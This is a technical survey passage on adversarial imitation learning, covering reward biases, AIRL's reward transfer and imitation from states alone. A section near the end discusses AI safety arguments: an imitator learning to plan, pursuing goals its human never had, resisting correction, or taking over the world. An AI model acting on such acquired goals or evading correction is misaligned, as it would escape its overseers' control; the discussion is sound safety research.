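Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. An always-positive reward such as softplus(ℓ) therefore encourages the policy to prolong the episode, an effect called survival bias. The reward log D is always negative, so the policy does better by ending the episode early, which is called termination bias.

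Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate survival bias with three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. A second policy returns from s₂ to s₁ once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. The optimal discriminator for these two trajectories follows from how often each step occurs:

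| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping policy's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| s₂ to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop wins, even though the discriminator is optimal and gives the step back to s₁ the lowest possible reward. A policy that circled for ever would collect 34.8 from the same discriminator. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The base rescales both returns and doesn't affect which is larger.)

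In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out a general condition for when looping gives at least as much discounted reward as finishing. They assume a discriminator that gives a reward R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, a policy can take R and finish, or it can loop, receiving 0 first and then R on every second step. Looping gives at least as much if γ/(1 − γ²) is at least 1, which is true for any discount factor γ of 0.618 or more, and the discount factors used in practice are close to 1.

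In other tasks the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every pair. The policy therefore received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever the robot did, and never used a demonstration. It reached a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning did. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy can learn something about hopping just from being rewarded for each step the robot stays up. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert does.

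### Giving the end of the episode its own reward

The proof that GAIL matches the expert assumes that every policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. In the three-state example, the expert's two steps account for only 1.99 of them. The other 98.01 come after the expert reaches the goal, a period the discriminator gets no data from.

Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add the time after an episode ends to the data. The learner spends this time in an absorbing state, which it never leaves. In this state, an extra input to the discriminator is 1 and all its other inputs are 0. The extra input is 0 in every other state. Both the expert's recordings and the policy's include transitions involving the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state.

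In the three-state example we can compute the effect from the discounted visits:

| Step | Expert's visits | Looping policy's visits | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1 | 1.98 | 0.409 |
| s₂ to s₁ | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| s₂ to goal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.703 |
| Absorbing state | 98.01 | 96.06 | 0.703 |

The expert's return is now 70.03 and the loop's is 69.05. Looping no longer gives the higher return, because it delays arrival in a state that now gives a reward of 0.703 per step.

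Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, which people had recorded in virtual reality. Their algorithm, which includes the repair and also trains the discriminator on stored samples to reduce the practice needed, learned the tasks quickly. Computing the absorbing state's total contribution directly, as γr/(1 − γ), was much less stable than letting the learner estimate it step by step.

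### Rewards that can be positive or negative

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to use the plain logit as the reward. They call this a neutral reward function because it can be positive or negative. If expert actions earn R and others earn −R, every wasted step reduces the return, and looping before the goal never earns more than finishing, whatever the discount factor. Ending the episode early with a non-expert action also earns less than following the expert to the end.

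They compared reward functions on five small grid-world tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. DistShift has lava beside the route. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

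| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Logit | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive reward failed on almost every task, with agents wandering until the time limit. A constant penalty solved Empty without any demonstrations. The logit's lead over log D is small given only three training runs, but it leads the learned absorbing-state reward on GoToDoor by a larger margin.

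Jena and colleagues attribute that failure to the single absorbing state, which is the same whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. In the three-state calculation above, the absorbing state supplies about 69 of the expert's 70 points of return, so a policy that ended its episode the wrong way could still collect most of that return. Their version of the method was also slow to converge, which may account for part of the gap.

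The logit can take either sign, but when the discriminator is optimal, its mean over the policy's own samples is minus the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is negative until the policy matches the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the untrained policy, so most rewards are negative and the policy learns to finish the episode instead of imitating. This pull towards finishing does little harm in the grid worlds, where the expert finishes in about ten steps, but it could be ruinous in a game where the expert stays alive for a long time.

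Results from Chirra and colleagues fit this. With the same settings for every reward, the logit did slightly better than GAIL's softplus on simulated robots but poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. They suspect that negative rewards led agents to end episodes early there.

Episode length helps explain the contrast. Following common practice, Chirra and colleagues ran every robot episode for exactly 1,000 steps. Every policy then receives any constant term in the reward the same number of times, so neither bias can appear. A benchmark with fixed-length episodes can therefore rank reward functions highly even if some would fail when episode length varies. On MinAtar, fixing the length made performance significantly worse, so they let those episodes end naturally.

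### A reward function found by search

All four formulas came from people working with divergences. Chirra and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had a language model search for a better one. They started with the four formulas written as short programs. In each of ten generations, they drew 20 pairs from the current population, gave GPT-4.1-mini each pair's code and scores, and asked it to write a new function that combined the pair's strengths. The ten best functions formed the next population.

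To score a candidate, they trained policies with it on MinAtar's SpaceInvaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policies' behaviour and the expert's. This distance is the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. The search took three hours and tried 200 candidates. The winner was

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

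where sigmoid(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), which is D itself. The reward follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with values of 0.002 at ℓ = −2, 0.25 at 0 and 0.86 at 2. On SpaceInvaders it cut the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas. Chirra and colleagues call imitation learning with this reward DAIL, for discovered adversarial imitation learning.

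They then tested the formula on tasks not used in the search, averaging over 16 training runs. On two other MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, it beat all four earlier formulas on every aggregate measure. On five simulated robot tasks, it had the highest mean return but a slightly lower median than the logit. The logit also beat it on Reacher, the arm-reaching task. On SpaceInvaders, the formula kept its advantage over GAIL when they replaced PPO with A2C, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

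A wider comparison included rewards from three more f-divergences (Pearson, squared Hellinger and total variation) and a version of GAIL that trains the discriminator on a Wasserstein objective. The evolved reward came first on five of seven tasks. The three f-divergence rewards scored about zero on both MinAtar games. All three are negative for any pair the policy produces more often than the expert does, so termination bias may be the cause here too. On four of the robot tasks, the evolved reward also scored far above behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, an imitation method without a discriminator.

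These transfer results are returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On Hopper, the policy trained with the evolved reward scored 1.65, so it was doing something the expert did not. The experiments also do not test for survival bias. The evolved reward is never negative, so it could favor longer episodes, but the robot episodes had a fixed length and the MinAtar games reward staying alive. None of the tasks is like the Kuka arm task, where the expert ends the episode as soon as it can.

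Chirra and colleagues explain the improvement using the logits that occur in training. Most lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's softplus still returns 0.13, about 18% of its value at ℓ = 0, while the evolved reward returns less than 1% of its value at 0. The evolved reward therefore gives almost no reward for random behaviour but still separates mediocre pairs from good ones. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with it chose actions less randomly than GAIL's did, with a level of randomness close to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

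An experiment with the formula's parts supports this account. On SpaceInvaders, the functions that were closer to zero at the low end did better. The full product did best, followed by 0.5·(tanh(ℓ) + 1) alone and then sigmoid(ℓ) alone. All three stay between 0 and 1, so boundedness, which Chirra and colleagues also credit, cannot explain the differences. A second search on SpaceInvaders produced functions with similar shapes, and a search on Breakout returned the same formula, up to a factor of two, among its top five. OpenAI's evolution strategies, a search method that doesn't use a language model, did worse on six of eight tasks with the same number of trials.

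The advantage depends on how one regularises the discriminator, that is, on what restrains it from fitting its training samples too sharply. The search used a gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change steeply with the input. Average normalised returns over the three MinAtar games were:

| Regulariser | Evolved reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
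| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GAIL's reward scored higher than the evolved reward with no regulariser and with an entropy bonus. Changing the regulariser changed the evolved reward's average by up to 0.35, which is larger than the gap between the two rewards in four of the five rows. On Asterix, GAIL with weight decay scored 1.44, while the evolved reward with its usual gradient penalty scored 0.66.

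Chirra and colleagues state that their formula corresponds to no valid f-divergence and therefore has no convergence guarantee. They may be conceding too much, because the formula rises with the density ratio everywhere, so by the slope rule above it belongs to some convex f when the discriminator is optimal. But this would give it only the limited guarantee that the older formulas have. They also suggest that a formula that adapts to the stage of training might do better than theirs, which stays fixed.

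## Does the discriminator learn what the expert was trying to do?

A reward function is worth keeping if someone can use it to train a new policy from scratch, perhaps for a robot with a different body. GAIL's discriminator is poorly suited to this because its output depends on how the expert's behaviour differs from the current policy's, and successful training removes that difference.

### What remains after a perfect match

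Once the walker on firm ground and sand always stays on the sand, as the expert does, its discounted visits equal the expert's. D* is then 1/2 for the two pairs that still occur, moving from firm ground and staying on the sand, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 for each. The expert went to the sand for the food, but the final reward is no higher on sand than on firm ground.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it ends up outputting 0.5 for every state and action. But the theory fixes the output at 0.5 only where the expert goes. Elsewhere, the output depends on whatever the network happened to learn earlier in training.

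Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, where a constant reward is a valid solution if the entropy weight λ is zero, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal under it. With a positive weight, a small difference between the actions' rewards remains. In the 80/20 example with λ = 0.1, the reward for action a stays 0.115 above the reward for b.

Saving the discriminator earlier in training doesn't solve the problem. When the policy in that example chooses *a* 90% of the time, *b* gets the higher reward, although the expert prefers *a*. Fu and colleagues also warn that a learned reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies. It then gives poor guidance to a new policy trained from scratch, which will behave much like those early ones. To reduce the effect, they trained their discriminators on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds as well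 as the current one.

Training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward is therefore a harder test of that reward than scoring the policy during adversarial training. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) applied this test to a method designed to produce reusable rewards. In unchanged environments, the new policies reached the expert's level on every task except Hopper.

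### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even a discriminator that kept all its information could not settle what the expert wanted, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can add

γh(s′) − h(s)

to the reward for going from state s to state s′, for any function h, without changing which policy is optimal. This is called potential-based reward shaping. The added terms cancel along a trajectory. Entering a state adds γ times its h, and leaving it one step later, when rewards count for γ times as much, subtracts the same amount. Over an endless episode only −h(s₀) is left, for the starting state, and the policy has no influence on that.

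Shaping can speed up learning in the original environment, but a shaped reward may fail in a new one. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms. From the hall, action a leads to room A and action b leads to room B. The only way out of either room is back to the hall. The true reward is 1 for a step that starts in A, −1 for a step that starts in B and 0 in the hall. Let h be 0 for the hall, 1 for A and −1 for B, with γ = 1:

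| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to A (action a) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A to hall | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hall to B (action b) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B to hall | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through A earns 1 and a round trip through B loses 1. The expert chooses action a under either reward, so we can't tell from recordings of its behaviour which reward it had.

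Suppose someone swaps the doors, so that a leads to B. If an algorithm had stored the shaped reward as "1 for choosing a in the hall", a new policy trained on it would still choose a and lose 1 of the true reward on every round trip. The true reward depends only on the room, so a policy trained on it would choose b.

### Separating the reward from the environment

AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, keeps GAIL's training loop but builds the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

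D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / [ exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s) ]

The learner can compute π(a|s), so training only has to find f. The logit, which serves as the policy's reward, is f − log π(a|s). When the policy matches the expert perfectly, D is still 1/2, but exp(f) must now equal the expert's probability of the action. In the 80/20 example, f ends at log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for a and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for b, so f still reflects the expert's preference even though D is 1/2 for both actions.

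If the expert maximises reward plus entropy, the log of its action probability equals the action's advantage, which is the expected return after taking the action minus the expected return from the state in general. The advantage takes in everything that follows the action in the training environment, so f on its own is a shaped reward like the one that failed when the doors changed. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned functions:

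f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In a deterministic environment the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s, including the entropy bonus. The two expressions have the same form, so ideally g learns the true reward and h learns V. One can then discard h and train new policies on g.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

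- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The environment is deterministic and "decomposable".
- Training reaches the optimal f.

Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

The hall and its rooms fail this condition. The hall can lead to A or B, which links the rooms, but no state can lead to both the hall and a room, so some of the reward can move from the rooms to the hall without affecting behaviour. Suppose g is 1 in the hall, 0 in A and −2 in B. A round trip still totals 1 through A and −1 through B. But in a new environment where the policy can also stand still, it would stay in the hall for 1 per step and get no true reward, although it could get true reward by staying in A. If the expert could have stood still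 in the training environment, the hall would have been linked to the rooms.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because the shaping result implies that r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) also works under any dynamics, provided s′ is the state the action actually leads to. Their proof shows only that some action-dependent rewards fail.

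Learning a reward that depends only on states is different from learning from examples that contain only states. AIRL still needs the expert's actions when its reward depends only on states, because evaluating D on a recorded step requires computing π(a|s) for the action the expert took. A GAIL-style discriminator trained on recordings without actions still compares the expert with the current policy, so its output also becomes constant when the two match perfectly.

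### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL in small, randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it learned a shaped reward. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the other led to performance only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

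In one of two larger tests, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, the point had to go around the left side of a wall. The wall was then moved so that the point had to go around the right side. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently led to policies that reached the goal. Action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

In the other test, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the body to face forwards and crawl on the hind legs, unlike the original sideways run. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Policies trained on rewards from an earlier method, which classifies whole trajectories, scored about −44. A policy trained by GAIL on the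 healthy ant and transferred unchanged scored −58.8.

The reward evidently carried over some useful information, though the new policy got only 41% of the achievable score. The comparison with GAIL is limited because Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy instead of training a new policy on its discriminator. Their g was also a linear function of the state, which may have helped, since a linear function can encode few details of one environment. Restricting the reward to states lowered the score on HalfCheetah when the environment did not change. State-only AIRL scored 892, against 1,840 for the action-dependent version and 1,811 for the expert.

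### Does the reward transfer in later tests?

Later results are mixed. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined AIRL with an algorithm that reuses old samples. The combined method imitated the ant expert well, but policies trained on its reward failed to relearn to walk when the changed body required a very different gait. The paper suggests that the original ant test may have favoured AIRL because it enlarged two legs as well as shrinking two. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added a regulariser based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. With the front legs disabled, its policies came close to the expert's score in all five trials.

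In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL. They attribute several unsuccessful tests to the reinforcement learning algorithm that others had paired with it, soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored samples and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. According to their derivation, a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term, the average log-probability of the next action. That term depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the training environment. They propose learning the reward with PPO and using SAC only to train a policy in the new environment.

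They tested this on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. The combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The combination also worked with rewards saved at six different points late in training. These experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation, which assumes that the expert maximised reward alone while the learner also maximised entropy. In Fu and colleagues' setting, the expert and the learner both receive the entropy bonus, and the extra term cancels.

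The recovery theorem has drawn criticism too. Its proof requires that all the states reachable from s in one step share the same value of a shaping function. That follows if each action has one definite outcome. If outcomes are random, only the average value after each action has to agree, so decomposability isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

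where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They give a three-state matrix that is decomposable but fails this test. Two of its states are inescapable, and the remaining state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3.

The new condition doesn't seem sufficient either. The hall and its two rooms satisfy it, with rank 2 for three states, yet the reward that moved from the rooms to the hall failed to transfer. The derivation averages the shaping equation over the expert's actions, so it drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which rules out most alternative rewards.

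Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), two of whom worked on the earlier argument, extend it in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since the true transition matrix is usually unknown, they treat it as random and show that the rank condition holds with high probability when there are very many states. Their basic model draws each row of the matrix from a flat distribution, so almost any state can follow any other. A walking robot doesn't fit this model, because each posture leads only to similar ones. They also extend the result to cases where some facts, such as the positions of obstacles, are known. They conclude that poor transfer comes from variance in training and not from AIRL itself, but showing that the rank condition usually holds can't establish this if the condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is recovered.

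### When the learner can't copy the expert

Instead of trying to recover the expert's reward, one could train only for behaviour that nobody can tell from the expert's. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains that this is attractive because a perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do. But he objects that most realistic systems will be unable to copy a person exactly, and the closest imitation they can manage may defeat the person's purpose.

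In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a human who succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the human best by failing every time.

We can check this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, treating each trial as one sample. If the robot always stacks slowly, it never does anything the human does, so the divergence is at its maximum of 0.69. The divergence falls to 0.61 if the robot fails in half its trials, and to 0.59 if it always fails. GAIL's reward also favors failing over stacking slowly. An optimal discriminator outputs 0 for slow stacking, so the reward is zero. Even if the robot always fails, D is 0.05/1.05 = 0.048, so failing gets a positive reward.

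A real discriminator might give the robot partial reward, because many of its postures would resemble the human's. If the discriminator received only the final position of the blocks, the slow robot could match the human exactly, with 95% success. But whoever hides the speed must already know that it doesn't matter to the purpose of the task, and the demonstrations don't show that.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, has a similar example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn that any player who collects a star is human. A learner trained on that signal will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. The classifier has correctly learned what distinguishes the two players, but that may not be what either was trying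 to achieve.

Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a reward inferred from the human or a rater's score for each action. He thinks this is sensible but wants to avoid some of the problems with maximisation. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that the human should adapt as well. It proposes a version of adversarial training with a human (Hugh), a learner (Arthur) and a discriminator (Eva). Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while still always completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

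Hugh always succeeds, so if Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur can't fool her when he fails. Arthur can therefore learn the task if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. But the abilities they share may be much weaker than those either has alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but they have no way of moving in common.

The scheme also requires more of the human than GAIL does, because Hugh must keep producing new demonstrations and understand Eva's judgements well enough to change his behaviour. Christiano notes that researchers already do some of this informally when they choose tasks, and ways of doing them, that their systems can imitate.

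### Could a good imitator acquire goals of its own?

David Krueger raised a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to predict them may learn to plan, though probably not exactly as the human does. For instance, if the person plans only a limited time ahead, the model might learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner could pursue goals the person never had, and Krueger thinks it might be dangerous.

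He himself lists several reasons for doubt. The human may rely on information that the model lacks, which could lead the model to a very different solution. Small errors in imitation may be harmless, and designers could restrict the model to forms that can't plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

One commenter on Krueger's post replied that adversarial training offers some protection. If the person being imitated accepts correction and the imitator doesn't, their actions should differ, and a discriminator could detect the difference. This works only if the discriminator judges correctly in situations outside its training data. The discriminator also sees only the imitator's actions, so it could miss a plan that hasn't affected them yet. Krueger answered that he didn't expect imitation to become good enough in the near future to pass an ideal discriminator, and that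 he was concerned with the systems people would actually build.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in more detail in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that a learner capable of taking over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a planner that tried to do so would predict human behaviour badly. A model that acted like a human in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few would also be needlessly complicated. They expect training to make any small change that would improve the model's accuracy.

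Their case is strongest for a learner that has finished training, because a network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and behave badly in between. They also restrict the argument to supervised learners, such as those trained by behavioural cloning, because reinforcement learners choose actions to maximise reward. Adversarial imitation falls between the two. It aims to imitate the expert, but its policy can also raise its reward by finding behaviour that the discriminator wrongly attributes to the expert.

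## What is lost when the examples show states but no actions?

The methods described so far need recordings that include the expert's actions, and often nobody can supply them. A video of a person lifting a cup shows how the arm moves but not the torques at the joints. The same goes for most of the videos online from which a robot might otherwise learn. Without actions, behavioural cloning has nothing to predict. GAIL fails as well, because its discriminator's objective includes the term

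Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a)

which is an average over the expert's state-action pairs. The policy's half of the objective causes no difficulty, since the learner can record its own actions.

### From actions to transitions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, replace the cost c(s,a) with a cost c(s,s′) that depends on a state and the state that follows it. Every two consecutive states in a recording then provide a sample. The corresponding occupancy measure counts transitions:

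ρ(s,s′) = Σₐ ρ(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

where P(s′|s,a) is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Their algorithm, GAIfO, keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator (s,s′) instead of (s,a).

Their theorem adapts Ho and Ermon's result. Suppose we infer a transition cost from the expert and then run reinforcement learning on it. According to the theorem, the resulting policy has the same transition occupancy as one that minimises

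ψ*(ρ_π(s,s′) − ρ_E(s,s′))

With GAIL's regulariser, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two transition occupancies, up to constants, and it is smallest when they are equal.

Torabi and colleagues leave out the entropy term, which makes the theorem slightly weaker than it sounds. Without entropy, many policies can be optimal for an inferred cost. For example, every policy is optimal if the cost is constant. The matching policy is among the optimal ones, but reinforcement learning on that cost might find another. GAIfO avoids this problem because it reduces the divergence directly.

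Policies with equal transition occupancies earn equal returns under any reward of the form r(s,s′), even if the environment is random. They may choose different actions, because the sum over actions in the formula above discards how often the policy took each one. If two buttons open the same door, a policy that presses the left one has the same transition occupancy as a policy that presses the right one. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert.

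### Why one state at a time is not enough

Suppose four states form a ring, numbered 0 to 3 clockwise. The expert always steps clockwise and the learner always steps anticlockwise, each from a random starting state. Both spend a quarter of their time in each state.

| Discriminator's input | Expert's share | Learner's share | Optimal D |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
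| Step from 1 to 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

A discriminator on single states outputs one half everywhere, so its reward gives the learner no incentive to reverse direction. The same would be true if the learner stood still, because with a random starting state it would still spend a quarter of its time in each state on average. A discriminator on transitions never errs, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum. Torabi and colleagues raise the same objection and warn that matching single states may fail on cyclic tasks.

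*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) nevertheless uses a discriminator on single states. The method replaces D(s,a) with D(s) as an approximation, on the assumption that the true reward depends mainly on the state. In the ring example, this is consistent if the reward depends only on the state, because both walkers then earn the same reward, but it fails if the goal was to walk clockwise.

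In many robot tasks, a single state is more informative than a position on the ring because it includes velocities, which show which way the robot is moving. Transitions can still help. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that GAIfO scored 3,955 with transitions and 2,897 with single states on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, but about the same with either on Hopper.

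### The exact size of the loss

Yang and colleagues also derive how much matching transitions leaves out. Consider the occupancy of whole triples (s,a,s′). We can factor it in two ways:

ρ(s,a,s′) = ρ(s,a) P(s′|s,a) = ρ(s,s′) ρ(a|s,s′)

The last factor is the inverse dynamics, the distribution of the action given a state and its successor. By Bayes' rule,

ρ_π(a|s,s′) = P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b P(s′|s,b) π(b|s)

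Now take the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's triples and the expert's. If both act in the same environment, P(s′|s,a) appears in both numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancels, so the divergence over triples equals the divergence over state-action pairs. With the other factorisation, the logarithm of the ratio splits into a part for the transition and a part for the action. Equating the two gives

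KL over (s,a) = KL over (s,s′) + average KL between the inverse dynamics

where each divergence runs from the policy to the expert and the average is over the policy's transitions. Yang and colleagues call the last term the inverse dynamics disagreement. It is never negative, so a policy that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches its transitions, but the reverse can fail.

GAIfO uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which Yang and colleagues prove the identity only up to a term that vanishes as the transition occupancies converge. An exact version exists because this divergence equals the information that a sample gives about its label (expert or policy). The gap is therefore the additional information about the label that the action would give a discriminator that already receives s and s′.

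The cancellation requires the expert and the learner to have the same dynamics, P. If the expert is a person and the learner is a robot, P differs and the identity no longer holds. The robot may also be unable to produce some of the person's transitions.

### One action per transition, and two

On the ring the gap is zero. Only a clockwise action leads from 0 to 1, so the inverse dynamics put probability 1 on it for every policy that makes the step. Suppose the expert goes clockwise 90% of the time and the learner 75%. The divergence is

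0.75 log(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.1) = 0.092

whether we compute it over state-action pairs or over transitions.

Now suppose a robot can push a box to the next square with a gentle push that uses 1 unit of energy or a hard push that uses 5. The box ends up in the same place, and the state does not include the energy used. The expert pushes gently 90% of the time and the learner 50%. Their transitions are identical, so the divergence over (s,s′) is 0, while the divergence over (s,a) is

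0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

All of this is inverse dynamics disagreement. The learner uses 3 units per push on average and the expert 1.4, but the transition discriminator outputs one half for both pushes, so it cannot correct the difference. In *MobILE*, Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) point out that without further assumptions no algorithm can learn to optimise an action-dependent cost from states alone. Adding the battery's charge to the recorded state would solve this particular problem, because the two pushes would then lead to different states.

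Guessing the missing actions does not solve the problem. A learner could train an inverse dynamics model on its own experience to infer the action behind each transition, then apply the model to the expert's recordings. But Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* that the inverse dynamics depend on the policy that chose the actions, so a learner that pushes hard half the time would infer that the expert does too.

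Yang and colleagues tested the effect in a grid world. Reaching the target added 100 points to the score, and each ordinary move subtracted 1. They then added equivalent actions, which had the same effect as an ordinary move but subtracted 5. The table gives average scores. With one action per move, a score of 86 corresponds to 14 moves. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score for a learner that makes 14 moves and chooses at random among equivalent actions.

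| Equivalent actions per move | GAIL | GAIfO | GAIfO with added entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | 65 | 58 |
| 4 | 69 | 48 | 56 | 44 |
| 11 | 69 | 28 | 49 | 35 |

GAIL and GAIfO score the same when only one action produces each move. When several actions produce the same move, GAIfO does about as well as random choice, as one would expect if the discriminator gives no information about which of them to use. GAIL's score also falls, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a harder learning problem.

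Their remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the entropy of its state-action occupancy high. They show that once the transitions match, the inverse dynamics disagreement is at most a constant minus this entropy. The reward guards against a bad guess but does not show which action the expert prefers. In the box example, an even split gives a disagreement of 0.51. Always pushing hard would give 2.30, but always pushing gently would give only 0.11, and maximising entropy moves the policy away from that choice. If the expert never pushes hard, the constant is infinite and the bound gives no information. The bound also does not explain why the method did better than random choice in the grid world.

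### Robots whose motion reveals the force

How often does a transition have only one possible action? Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that on robots it nearly always does. Determinism alone would not be enough, since both pushes in the box example have certain outcomes. Their argument uses the equation of motion

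u = M(q) q̈ + C(q,q̇) q̇ + G(q)

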